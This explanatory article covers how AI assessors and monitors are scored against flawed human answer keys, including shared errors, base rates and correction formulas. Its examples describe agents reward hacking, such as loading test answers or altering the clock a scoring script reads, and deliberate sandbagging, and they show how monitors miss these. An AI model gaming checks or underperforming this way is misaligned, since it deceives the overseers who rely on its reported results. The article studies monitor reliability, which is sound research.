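# Scoring AI assessors against imperfect human answer keys

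## What an answer key is and how an AI assessor is scored against it

An AI assessor is an AI system that judges the output or behavior of another system. It might judge whether an answer is correct, whether a response gives dangerous help, or whether an agent (a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other tools) cheated. Evaluators rely on assessors because they have too much to read. One evaluation can produce more than a thousand transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) call such tools "scanners" in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*; other researchers write "LLM judge", "autograder" or "monitor". To test an assessor, researchers usually take items that people have already judged and count how often the assessor gives the same verdict.

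Suppose an agent has to train a small classifier without using the test answers, but somewhere in a three-hundred-step transcript it writes a helper script that loads them. Two people read the transcript, miss the script and pass the run as clean. An AI assessor flags the run as cheating. A third person finds the line that loads the answers and confirms the flag. Unless someone corrects the answer key, the flag still counts as a false alarm in the assessor's score.

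That example is invented, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) documents real ones. Its evaluator is an AI system that decides whether a response shows a successful jailbreak, meaning that a user got a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The evaluator's verdict differed from the human label on 84 responses. Reviewers then labeled all 84 again without seeing either earlier verdict. Of the 10 responses that only the evaluator had flagged, the reviewers judged 2 to be jailbroken. Of the 74 that only the human labelers had flagged, they judged 16 not to be. The second review therefore supported the evaluator in 18 of the 84 cases that had counted against it, though that review can be wrong too.

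Other results often depend on these verdicts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it dropped them, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

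### Key, truth and score

An answer key, or key for short, is the set of recorded answers against which researchers score the assessor. Labelers are the people whose judgments supply the key. The truth is the right answer to an item, whether or not anyone knows it. The assessor's measured score is the share of items on which it agrees with the key. True accuracy, for the assessor or a labeler, is the share of items on which their answers agree with the truth. The labelers' true accuracy may not be higher than the assessor's.

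Anyone who has the answer key can calculate an assessor's measured score. People usually want to know the assessor's true accuracy, and they read the measured score as if it were that. This is harmless when the key is nearly perfect and the assessor is much less accurate than the human labelers, but it becomes a problem as the assessor's accuracy approaches or exceeds theirs.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark answers as factually correct or incorrect, and checked its marks against the human labels in TruthfulQA, a question-answering dataset. A table of counts from the paper shows how the usual measures work.

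| | Key: incorrect | Key: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: incorrect | 869 | 83 | 952 |
| Assessor: correct | 4 | 897 | 901 |
| Total | 873 | 980 | 1,853 |

The assessor and the key agree on 869 + 897 = 1,766 items, so the measured score is 95.3%. An incorrect answer counts as a "positive" because the assessor is looking for incorrect answers. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a judge calls positive, here 869/873, or 99.5%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that a judge calls negative, here 897/980, or 91.5%. Nearly all the disagreements are over answers that the assessor rejected and the labelers accepted. The paper describes these answers as typically right but hedged or incompletely phrased.

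Sensitivity and specificity are defined against the truth, but the calculation uses the answer key instead. The 99.5% and 91.5% are therefore the assessor's sensitivity and specificity only if all 1,853 labels are right. Both figures also depend on which samples the researchers kept. They started with 2,000 and dropped 147 that were classified as hallucinated at first and as factual on a re-check, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

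Some keys support only one of these figures. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its monitor on cheating examples that people had found by hand. A set containing only positives can be used to estimate sensitivity but provides no information about false alarms. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its logs with an AI tool and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that the tool reported. Checking only flagged cases exposes false alarms but leaves the runs that the tool passed unexamined.

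### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be high simply because most of the human labels are the same. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic detectors of agent behavior with a human reviewer. One detector looked for verification, meaning that the agent checked its own work, and 75 of the 81 human labels for that behavior were negative. A detector that always answered "no" would have matched 92.6% of the human labels.

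Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect if the two judges kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but handed out the verdicts at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the table above, the assessor marks 51.4% of items "incorrect" and the key marks 47.1%, so by chance they would agree on "incorrect" for 24.2% of items and on "correct" for 25.7%. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is therefore 0.499, and κ = (0.953 − 0.499)/(1 − 0.499), or about 0.91. The detector that always answers "no" gets 0, despite agreeing with the key on 92.6% of items. The real verification detector got 0.29.

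In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an AI judge and a human annotator sorted 300 generated texts into four categories and agreed on 85.0% of them. That is lower than 92.6%, but kappa was 0.72 because chance alone would have produced only about 46% agreement. Kappa does not show the direction of the errors, which matters to someone deciding whether to use the judge. Measured against the annotator's labels, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were false alarms, and it missed no positives.

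Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from chance, but not for errors in the key. An assessor that matches the key on every item, including the labelers' mistakes, has a kappa of 1.

### Errors that the assessor and the key share

A table comparing an assessor's answers with the key counts an item as agreement when both are wrong in the same way, so it cannot reveal these shared errors. How many there are depends on whether the assessor and the key err independently. Their errors are conditionally independent if, among items with the same true answer, an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely.

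Suppose an agent really cheated in 1,000 runs, of which the labelers miss 100 and the assessor misses 50, or 5%. Under conditional independence, the assessor also misses 5% of the 100 runs the labelers missed, so both miss about 5. But if the labelers and the assessor both tend to trust the agent's final summary of its work, a misleading summary can fool them both, and they might miss 40 of the same runs. These are shared errors, meaning that two judges give the same wrong answer on the same items more often than independence would predict. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the assessor is scored as correct on all 40 runs.

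There is no particular reason to expect independence when the assessor was trained on human judgments, or when the labeler works with the assessor's output on the screen. The assumption is tempting because it makes the arithmetic easy.

### Why a correct assessor can disagree with the key

An assessor can be right and still disagree with the key because the key contains a slip, the labelers lacked the skill or information to answer correctly, or the question has no single answer.

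The simplest errors in an answer key are slips, such as clicking the wrong box, skipping a page, or building a test item carelessly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks scientific results and data for faults. The researchers planted faults in some items and built others to be clean. The auditor flagged several of the supposedly clean items, and it was right, because one report described a run that no file performed and one unit label contradicted the code's documentation. Working conditions also matter. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the reviewer could see the detector's automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 traces, confirmed them all in one step. A reviewer who works that way will let some of the detector's mistakes into the key.

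A careful labeler can still lack the skill or the information to get an item right. Someone who does not know the programming language cannot tell a clever optimization from a trick. Sometimes the transcript does not contain the answer. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer could be deception or a mistake, depending on the agent that produced it. An assessor that sees more may do better. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning from its monitors, the monitors got worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), while their detection of cheating hardly changed. Labelers who cannot see that reasoning would presumably also be worse at detecting sandbagging.

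The remaining case is the ambiguous item, for which more than one answer is defensible under the instructions. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a Reddit comment that five people tagged for emotion in five different ways. The answer key included any emotion that at least two of them had chosen, so the recorded answer is "approval", even though three of the five did not pick it.

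A single batch of disagreements can have several of these causes. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text. The key recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim, but the judges could flag any departure from the source. Reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found no real ones. In 22 cases the judge had caught a real error other than that false claim, 2 were mistakes in the key, and 1 stayed unclear. Most of the disagreement arose because the key covered a narrower question than the one the judges were given.

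### Deference to AI advisors

Some arguments for the safety of AI systems depend on being able to tell a good assessor from a good imitator of people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out arguments a developer could give that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. For the most advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on deference, in which AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers assert that the system is safe. The advisors must be able to judge safety at least as reliably as people do, and must do so consistently. Clymer and colleagues think the advisors' competence should be easy to verify by observing their behavior, which seems optimistic if that means scoring them against human answers. Deference is most useful where people cannot check the work, as with thousands of pages of technical research, so developers must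 first test an advisor on questions that people can check. On those questions a perfect imitator of the labelers gets full marks and a better judge gets fewer, so agreement with people cannot by itself establish that an advisor is more reliable than they are. In one version of the argument, several advisors must agree, and the developer claims that they are unlikely to be wrong together. That is close to assuming conditional independence, and Clymer and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Some deference is already happening. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the hack of the platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, the investigators had to defer substantially to AI analysts whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

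### MALT, a human-reviewed key

In October 2025 METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset for testing assessors of this kind. METR had begun using AI monitors to look for behavior that could spoil its evaluations, but it had no ground truth to check the monitors against. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks. The labels mainly cover sandbagging and "generalized reward hacking", in which an agent bypasses or ignores the constraints of its task. Finer labels mark behavior such as giving up early or hardcoding a solution, and one transcript can have several labels.

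METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand and found 1,676 with some labeled behavior and 1,014 benign. To find natural cases of reward hacking, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and used some automated classification. A person then reviewed every reward-hacking run before it was added to the dataset. This yielded only 103 unprompted examples, all of a kind that such searches can find. Natural sandbagging was even rarer, so METR instructed models to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the written reasoning. METR concedes that the prompted examples are often obvious, so a monitor's sensitivity on them probably overstates how well it detects subtler cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same shortage in a different answer key.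 Human graders found very few violations in most benchmarks, so the researchers added synthetic ones.

When METR allowed the best monitors to flag 5% of the benign runs in MALT, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some misses were plain errors. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead altered the clock that the scoring script read, so that elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The assessor was wrong here, whereas the key was wrong in the invented example of the classifier, but the tally counts each case as one disagreement.

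METR reports monitor results on the reviewed runs only. It presumes the other 8,229 are benign, but estimates that about 6% of those labels, or roughly 490, are wrong. If those runs were scored, a monitor that made no mistakes would be marked as raising a false alarm on each mislabeled one. Even the reviewed labels are open to dispute, because they mark runs in which a model attempts a behavior, and METR notes that this can be ambiguous or up to interpretation. It does not consider a strong result on MALT either sufficient or necessary for detecting real-world risks.

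*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) later reused labels from MALT, combining parts of it with ten other datasets to test six language models as detectors of reward hacking. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long tool-using transcripts, than on the other sources. Quan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one cause, because length, task, type of behavior and labeling method all change together. Longer transcripts may be harder for the models to judge. They are also harder for labelers, and more errors in the answer key would also lower the measured accuracy.

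## How errors in the key change the score

Take items with a yes/no answer. Let *a* be the assessor's true accuracy and *e* the key's error rate, meaning the share of items on which the recorded answer is wrong. The assessor agrees with the key when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, since with only two possible answers two wrong ones must match. If their errors are independent, both are right on *a*(1 − *e*) of the items and both are wrong on (1 − *a*)*e*, so

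measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items. A perfect assessor scores 90%. An assessor with a true accuracy of 97% scores 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.10, or 87.6%.

The penalty (true accuracy minus measured score) is *e*(2*a* − 1), so it grows with the assessor's accuracy. With the same key, an assessor that is right 97% of the time loses 9.4 points, one that is right 80% of the time loses 6, and one that guesses by coin toss loses nothing. Gaps between assessors shrink by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so the three-point gap between the perfect assessor and the 97% one becomes 2.4 points. The ranking is still correct on average, but it takes more items to establish.

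This formula uses a single error rate for the key, which is too simple if labelers miss positives more often than they raise false alarms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version with two rates, for reviewers who mark a model's answers as right or wrong. If reviewers accept a share *s* of the right answers and a share *α* of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *θ* gets a score of *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*). With two rates, the score can also be too high. For example, if reviewers accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 82%. If both rates are known, the true accuracy is (score − *α*)/(*s* − *α*), here (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65 = 0.80.

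An assessor also cannot score above 1 − *e* without agreeing with some of the key's mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that its test labels are 97.1% accurate and warns that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with labeler error. Its best model scores 86.13%. If that model's errors are independent of the key's, the formula gives a true accuracy of about 88.4%, so the faulty labels lower its score by only about 2 percentage points.

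Errors in the key make a large difference when the required score is high. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated medical tests scored against an established diagnosis, which serves as the key. If a test must reach 99% sensitivity and the diagnosis is wrong for a random 5% of patients, a perfect test has a more than 99.999% chance of failing. Similarly, if human reviewers were wrong on 5% of cases, a perfect AI monitor would almost certainly fail a rule requiring it to match them on 99%.

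McHugh and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real trial of a sepsis test with 447 patients. They measured the test by AUC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher test score than a random patient without it. AUC was 0.887 among the 290 patients on whose diagnosis every doctor agreed, 0.852 among the 410 with at least a majority diagnosis, and 0.818 among all 447, when every patient had to have a diagnosis. When they added random errors to the diagnoses of the 290 clear cases, at the rates estimated for the two larger groups, AUC fell to 0.839 and 0.815. These values are fairly close to the observed ones, but the match is not conclusive. Patients who divide the doctors may also be harder for the test, in which case some of the decline comes from worse test performance rather than errors in the diagnoses.

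### Shared errors can reverse the ranking

Now drop independence, and let *c* be the share of items on which the assessor and the key are both wrong. The key alone is wrong on *e* − *c* of the items, so both are right on *a* − (*e* − *c*). Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

measured score = *a* − *e* + 2*c*

For a fixed number of assessor errors, each error the assessor shares with the key reduces their disagreements by two. Suppose the assessor is wrong on an item the key has right, and right on an item the key has wrong. They disagree on both items. If the assessor had instead made the key's error on the second item and answered the first correctly, they would agree on both.

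Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items. A third assessor is right on 93% of the items but repeats half of the labelers' errors, so 50 of its 70 errors are on items the labelers also got wrong.

| Assessor | Both right | Both wrong | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 97% accurate, independent errors | 873 | 3 | 87.6% |
| 93% accurate, repeats half of the labelers' errors | 880 | 50 | 93.0% |

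The third assessor is the least accurate but scores highest, and the perfect one comes second. If the third assessor's errors had been independent of the labelers' errors, it would have scored 84.4%. It scores higher than the 97% assessor once it repeats more than 23 of the labelers' 100 errors, and higher than the perfect assessor once it repeats more than 35. Its measured score happens to equal its true accuracy, so someone who checked only this assessor against the truth would conclude that the key was fine.

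A useless assessor can look competent if it shares enough of the key's errors. By the formula, an assessor that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, scores 80% against a key that is wrong on 30% of items if it shares all of those errors. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and a key with 30% correlated errors. The classifier got a relatively high Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Advocates of this measure recommend it because a high value is supposed to require good results on both positives and negatives. Foody found that, in general, independent errors in the key usually lower an accuracy measure, while strongly correlated errors raise it.

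McHugh and colleagues think that errors shared by a medical test and its comparator inflate the test's score only in rare cases, when both have little random error. This is less reassuring for an AI assessor trained on human judgments, because it can learn human errors from those judgments, while a blood test doesn't learn from the doctors who write the diagnoses.

Machine-learning benchmarks have a related problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the original labels from its accuracy on corrected ones. It corrected only items that an algorithm had flagged and people could settle, so it calls its estimate of the problem a loose lower bound. It also says its estimates favor higher-capacity models, which would compare less well if it had found more of the errors.

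### When the behavior is rare

When serious misbehavior is rare, as it usually is, even a small error rate can make many of the key's positives wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are truly bad, and that the labelers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. They correctly flag 80 of the bad transcripts and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. The key therefore contains 179 positives, and more than half of them are wrong. A perfect assessor would flag exactly the 100 bad transcripts.

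| | Key: bad | Key: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Assessor: clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The assessor's precision, the share of its flags that the key confirms, is 80/100 = 80%. Its recall, or sensitivity, is 80/179, or about 45%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the assessor misses most of the bad transcripts and that a fifth of its flags are false alarms. Raw agreement is 98.8%, but an assessor that never flagged anything would get 98.2%. Cohen's kappa is 0.57.

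Most of the loss in recall comes from the labelers' false alarms, even though their specificity looks excellent. If they caught every bad transcript, the perfect assessor's recall would still be only about 50%. If they instead kept their sensitivity at 80% but raised their specificity to 99.9%, the assessor's recall would be 89%.

If the same labelers had labeled a dataset with 3,000 bad transcripts instead of 100, the perfect assessor's recall would be 97%. Foody points out that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence (the share of items that are truly positive), as textbooks describe them, only when the key is perfect. In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% is scored against a key with 10% independent errors. When a tenth of the cases are positive, its apparent specificity is 79%, but its apparent sensitivity works out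 to 50%. An assessor's recall on two datasets can therefore differ because of prevalence alone, even if the same people labeled both.

Errors in the key also distort the estimate of how common the behavior is. In the example, the key marks 1.79% of transcripts as bad, but the true rate is 1%. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence and gave ways to adjust it.

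### Correcting for known error rates

If the labelers' sensitivity and specificity are known, and their errors are conditionally independent of the assessor's, simple algebra can undo the distortion. Let *Se* and *Sp* be the labelers' sensitivity and specificity, *N* the number of items, *K* the number of positives in the key, and *D* the unknown number of true positives. The key's positives are the true ones that the labelers caught plus their false alarms:

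*K* = *Se* · *D* + (1 − *Sp*)(*N* − *D*)

Solving for *D* gives (*K* − *N*(1 − *Sp*))/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1). In the example, this gives (179 − 100)/0.79 = 100, the correct number of bad transcripts.

The same reasoning works within the items that the assessor flagged. Call their number *A*, and let *B* be how many of them the key calls clean. Those *B* items are the true positives that the labelers missed plus the assessor's false alarms that the labelers correctly passed. Solving for the number of true positives among the flags gives (*A* · *Sp* − *B*)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1). Dividing by *D* gives the assessor's corrected sensitivity:

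sensitivity = (*A* · *Sp* − *B*) / (*K* − *N*(1 − *Sp*))

With *C* for the number of items that the assessor passed and the key calls bad, the matching formula is

specificity = ((*N* − *A*) · *Se* − *C*) / (*N* · *Se* − *K*)

For the perfect assessor, the first formula gives (99 − 20)/(179 − 100) = 79/79 and the second gives (7,920 − 99)/(8,000 − 179) = 7,821/7,821. Both equal 100%, so the correction raises recall from an apparent 45% to the true 100%.

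Staquet and colleagues published these equations in 1981. Gart and Buck had published an equivalent pair in 1966. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues compared Staquet's method with one they attributed to a 1996 paper by Brenner. They simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 patients in which the new test was better than the reference, worse or equally good. When errors were independent and prevalence was 30%, Staquet's method recovered the true values in all three cases, though they recommend more than 200 patients when the new test is better. The uncorrected sensitivity was too low by more than 0.1.

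The Brenner equations did worse than no correction at all. According to Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, Brenner's equations calculate the *apparent* sensitivity and specificity from the true ones, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues may have used them in the wrong direction. This is probably right, because the equations they print have the same form as Sherwin's for the apparent values. Applied to the table above, their Brenner formula lowers the perfect assessor's sensitivity from 45% to 27%, as expected if it adds the key's errors a second time. Their study is therefore good evidence for Staquet's method but provides little evidence about Brenner's.

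Umemneku Chikere and colleagues then applied the methods to clinical data. One study scored a cytology test against biopsy, which was assumed to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. Staquet's method raised the estimate of the test's sensitivity from 65% to 89%. In a study of devices for detecting tooth decay, where about 5% of the teeth were positive, the method gave sensitivities of 104% and 109%. When about 92% of the teeth were positive, it estimated the true prevalence at 120% and lowered the estimate of one device's specificity from 81% to 4%.

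Such impossible results can appear when prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. The denominator of the sensitivity formula is the number of positives in the key minus the expected number of false alarms. When true positives are rare, this is a small difference between two larger numbers, and chance can push it close to zero. In some of the simulations with a prevalence of 1% or 2%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. The transcript example has a prevalence of 1%, and its neat answer depends on the labelers making exactly 99 false alarms. Chance could easily produce ten more or ten fewer, which would move the corrected sensitivity to 89% or 114%, respectively.

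### Wrong error rates and shared errors

A small mistake about the labelers' specificity is just as harmful. This is what the formula gives for the perfect assessor when the labelers' specificity is really 99% but the evaluator assumes something else:

| Assumed specificity of the labelers | Corrected sensitivity of the perfect assessor |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 62% |
| 99.2% | 80% |
| 99.0% | 100% |
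| 98.8% | 134% |

An evaluator would need the labelers' judgments on about 9,500 transcripts known to be clean to estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Few evaluators will have that many. The labelers' *sensitivity* matters much less here, because it doesn't appear in the formula for the assessor's sensitivity.

Even with common conditions, the assumed rates can decide the result. Sherwin works through a study of 110 patients in which a test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. With 75% and 90% instead, they become 85% and 100%. (Sherwin's formula actually gives 101.5% for the last one.)

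Borrowing the key's error rate from earlier work is risky, since labelers who are reliable on short chat responses may not be reliable on long agent transcripts. *HERO* (2026), a method that uses historical data to improve the evaluation of generative models, depends on labelers being as reliable on the new task as on the old one. The paper calls its requirements mild but says they may not always hold. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* develops a correction for cases in which both the test and the reference depend on experts' interpretations, and uses the experts' kappa to measure how unreliable their interpretations are. It recommends having several experts interpret the same data as part of the study.

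Shared errors are the more serious problem because the correction can hide them. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, suppose an assessor misses the same 20 bad transcripts as the labelers and is otherwise perfect. Its true sensitivity is 80%. It flags 80 transcripts, and all of them are labeled bad in the key, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 80/179, again about 45%. It therefore scores better than the perfect assessor, with the same recall, higher precision and a kappa of 0.61 instead of 0.57. Its corrected sensitivity is (80 × 0.99 − 0)/79, or 100.3%, which an evaluator would round to 100% and then report that the assessor misses no bad transcripts.

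In the simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, every method they tried did poorly when the errors were clearly correlated. They suggest latent-class models, which a later section covers, for correlated errors or extreme prevalence. An impossible value doesn't prove that errors are correlated, since independent errors can also produce one, and a plausible value doesn't rule out correlation.

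### Good agreement with unreliable labels

These corrections assume that each item has a right answer, which labelers get wrong at a known rate. For many judgments nobody knows the rate, and labelers agree so little with each other that an assessor's agreement with them is hard to interpret. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines one such task, rating the quality of mathematics teaching in American elementary schools. The 63 human raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to calibrate their scoring. Even so, correlations between raters ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across the 13 aspects of teaching they scored.

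Hardy trained a family of encoders (models that turn text into numerical representations) to predict the ratings from lesson transcripts. The encoders' predictions had correlations of 0.33 to 0.57 with a randomly chosen human rater, higher than the correlation between two humans on all 13 aspects. The encoders also did better than the best individual rater by nearly any combination of standard measures. Hardy calls this performance "super-human" and is right to keep the term in quotation marks.

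A model can easily beat the agreement between two people when people are noisy. Random error in both raters lowers their correlation with each other, while a model that has learned the average rating adds little random error. If two equally good raters correlate at 0.27, as they did for the quality of the teacher's explanations, a model that predicted the average perfectly would correlate with one of them at about √0.27, or 0.52. The encoders reached 0.46. By the usual comparison, they would count as superhuman even if they had learned only what the raters have in common, including any bias.

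Hardy next asked how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers rather than differences between lessons, parts of a lesson or raters. This share, called generalizability, was 0.15 for human ratings of explanations and 0.00 for the encoders' ratings. The encoders had apparently picked up speech patterns that go with high scores but not with skill at explaining. The human figure is also poor, and reporting only the correlations would have hidden both problems.

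Another check correlates human and model ratings of *different* lessons by the same teacher, so that a quirk of one lesson can't make them agree. Hardy divided that correlation by the square root of the product of the two generalizabilities to estimate what it would be without measurement error. Hardy examined four aspects closely. The encoders did as well as humans on imprecise mathematical language and the handling of student errors, but worse on explanations, and the result for student reasoning was unclear. Hardy also estimated each rater's severity toward Black and white teachers. On the aspect where humans and encoders had the lowest correlations, all the encoders were biased against Black teachers.

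Hardy used the same methods to find value that simple agreement would have missed. For some aspects, Hardy estimated that one administrator observing two classes with help from several encoders would produce ratings as dependable as those of two administrators observing five lessons each. The older GPT models in the comparison, which earlier researchers had prompted but not trained for this task, would have made human ratings less reliable. Hardy still advises against using either kind of model for real decisions about teachers.

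### Training on a key that rejects right answers

Developers also use answer keys and AI judges as rewards in training, where a wrong verdict can change the model as well as its score. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. Across 814 training runs, the graders included conventional answer keys and several AI judges.

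In one setup, the judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98 of being correct. Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of the 12. Before training, the model could also answer 187 questions about former-state capitals that weren't in the training set. After training, it refused to answer 98% of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

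To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set the 12 by hand and changed nothing else in the grader. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the ordinary key, the model refused 5% of unseen questions about capitals of former states when all 12 verdicts were "right", and 90% when all 12 were "wrong". Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal this effect. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, against 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often, but the judges' models concentrated their refusals in particular categories.

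Using several judges didn't help, because the judges also shared errors and doubted the same answers. A majority vote of five rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two models lost 85% and 95% of the category as a result.

A conventional answer key can do similar harm. For NQ-open, a set of real search questions, the key accepts an answer only if its text matches a short reference answer. It rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged correct, compared with 4% to 13% on the other two datasets. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they settled. The rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and ended with a slightly lower reward than before training. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered "I don't know" to every question in four of six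 runs.

Wrong acceptances had less effect on answers to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorized those answers one at a time. In these experiments, the models generalized mainly from wrong rejections, although a scoring formula treats both kinds of error alike.

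Yue and Vance trained small models to answer questions, not to assess other systems, and they did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in open-ended writing. Still, their result is a reason to be careful when training an assessor on human verdicts. If labelers regularly dismiss correct flags for one kind of cheating, the assessor might stop flagging that kind altogether, and it would score higher for doing so on a test set from the same labelers. Before any training, Yue and Vance recommend collecting answers that the untrained model gives consistently or that an audit has confirmed, and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. They also recommend counting the trained model's refusals by kind of question.

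## Finding out how often the key is wrong

An evaluator can recheck the key rather than borrow its error rate from earlier work. Rechecking is slow and needs skilled people, so evaluators usually recheck only some items. They can draw items at random, take those that AI models flag as probably mislabeled, or take only the disputed items, where the assessor and the key disagree. Disputed items are few, and with yes/no answers either the assessor or the key is wrong on each one, but rechecking only these items makes the assessor look better than it is.

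In an invented example, the labelers and the assessor each get 100 of 1,000 yes/no items wrong. Both get 40 of the same items wrong, four times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent.

| | Labelers right | Labelers wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Assessor wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The assessor and the key agree on 840 + 40 = 880 items, so the measured score is 88%, but the assessor's true accuracy is 90%. We assume for now that a recheck, perhaps by a panel of experts, always gives the correct answer.

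### A random sample

If the evaluator rechecks a random 340 of the 1,000 items, about 34 should have a wrong answer in the key. That gives an error rate of about 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2.6 percentage points either way. The evaluator can also compare the assessor's answers with the rechecked ones to estimate the assessor's true accuracy with the same precision. Neither estimate requires an assumption about shared errors.

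The drawback is that most of the rechecking work changes nothing, because both the labelers and the assessor were right on about 286 of the 340 items. The problem is worse when the behavior is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the labelers missed 20 of the 100 bad ones, and a random sample of 340 would on average contain fewer than one of those 20.

### Rechecking only the disputes

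A perfect recheck of the 120 disputed items in the example finds that the assessor was right on 60 and the labelers were right on the other 60. The evaluator corrects the key on the 60 that the labelers got wrong, so the assessor now agrees with the key on 940 items. The assessor's score rises from 88% to 94%, 4 points above its true accuracy.

Those 4 points come from the 40 errors that the assessor and the key share. Nobody rechecked them because the assessor and the key agreed, so they still count as correct. Rechecking only the disputes can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse.

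As before, let *a* be the assessor's true accuracy, *e* the key's error rate and *c* the share of items on which both are wrong. After a perfect recheck of the disputes, only the errors that the assessor made alone still count against it. These are 1 − *a* − *c* of the items, so

score after rechecking disputes = *a* + *c*

Rechecking only the disputed items inflates scores most for assessors that repeat the labelers' mistakes. The earlier comparison included an assessor that was right on 93% of items but repeated half of the labelers' errors. With its disputes rechecked, it would score 98%. The assessor that was right on 97% of items and made independent errors would score 97.3%, so the less accurate assessor would still rank higher.

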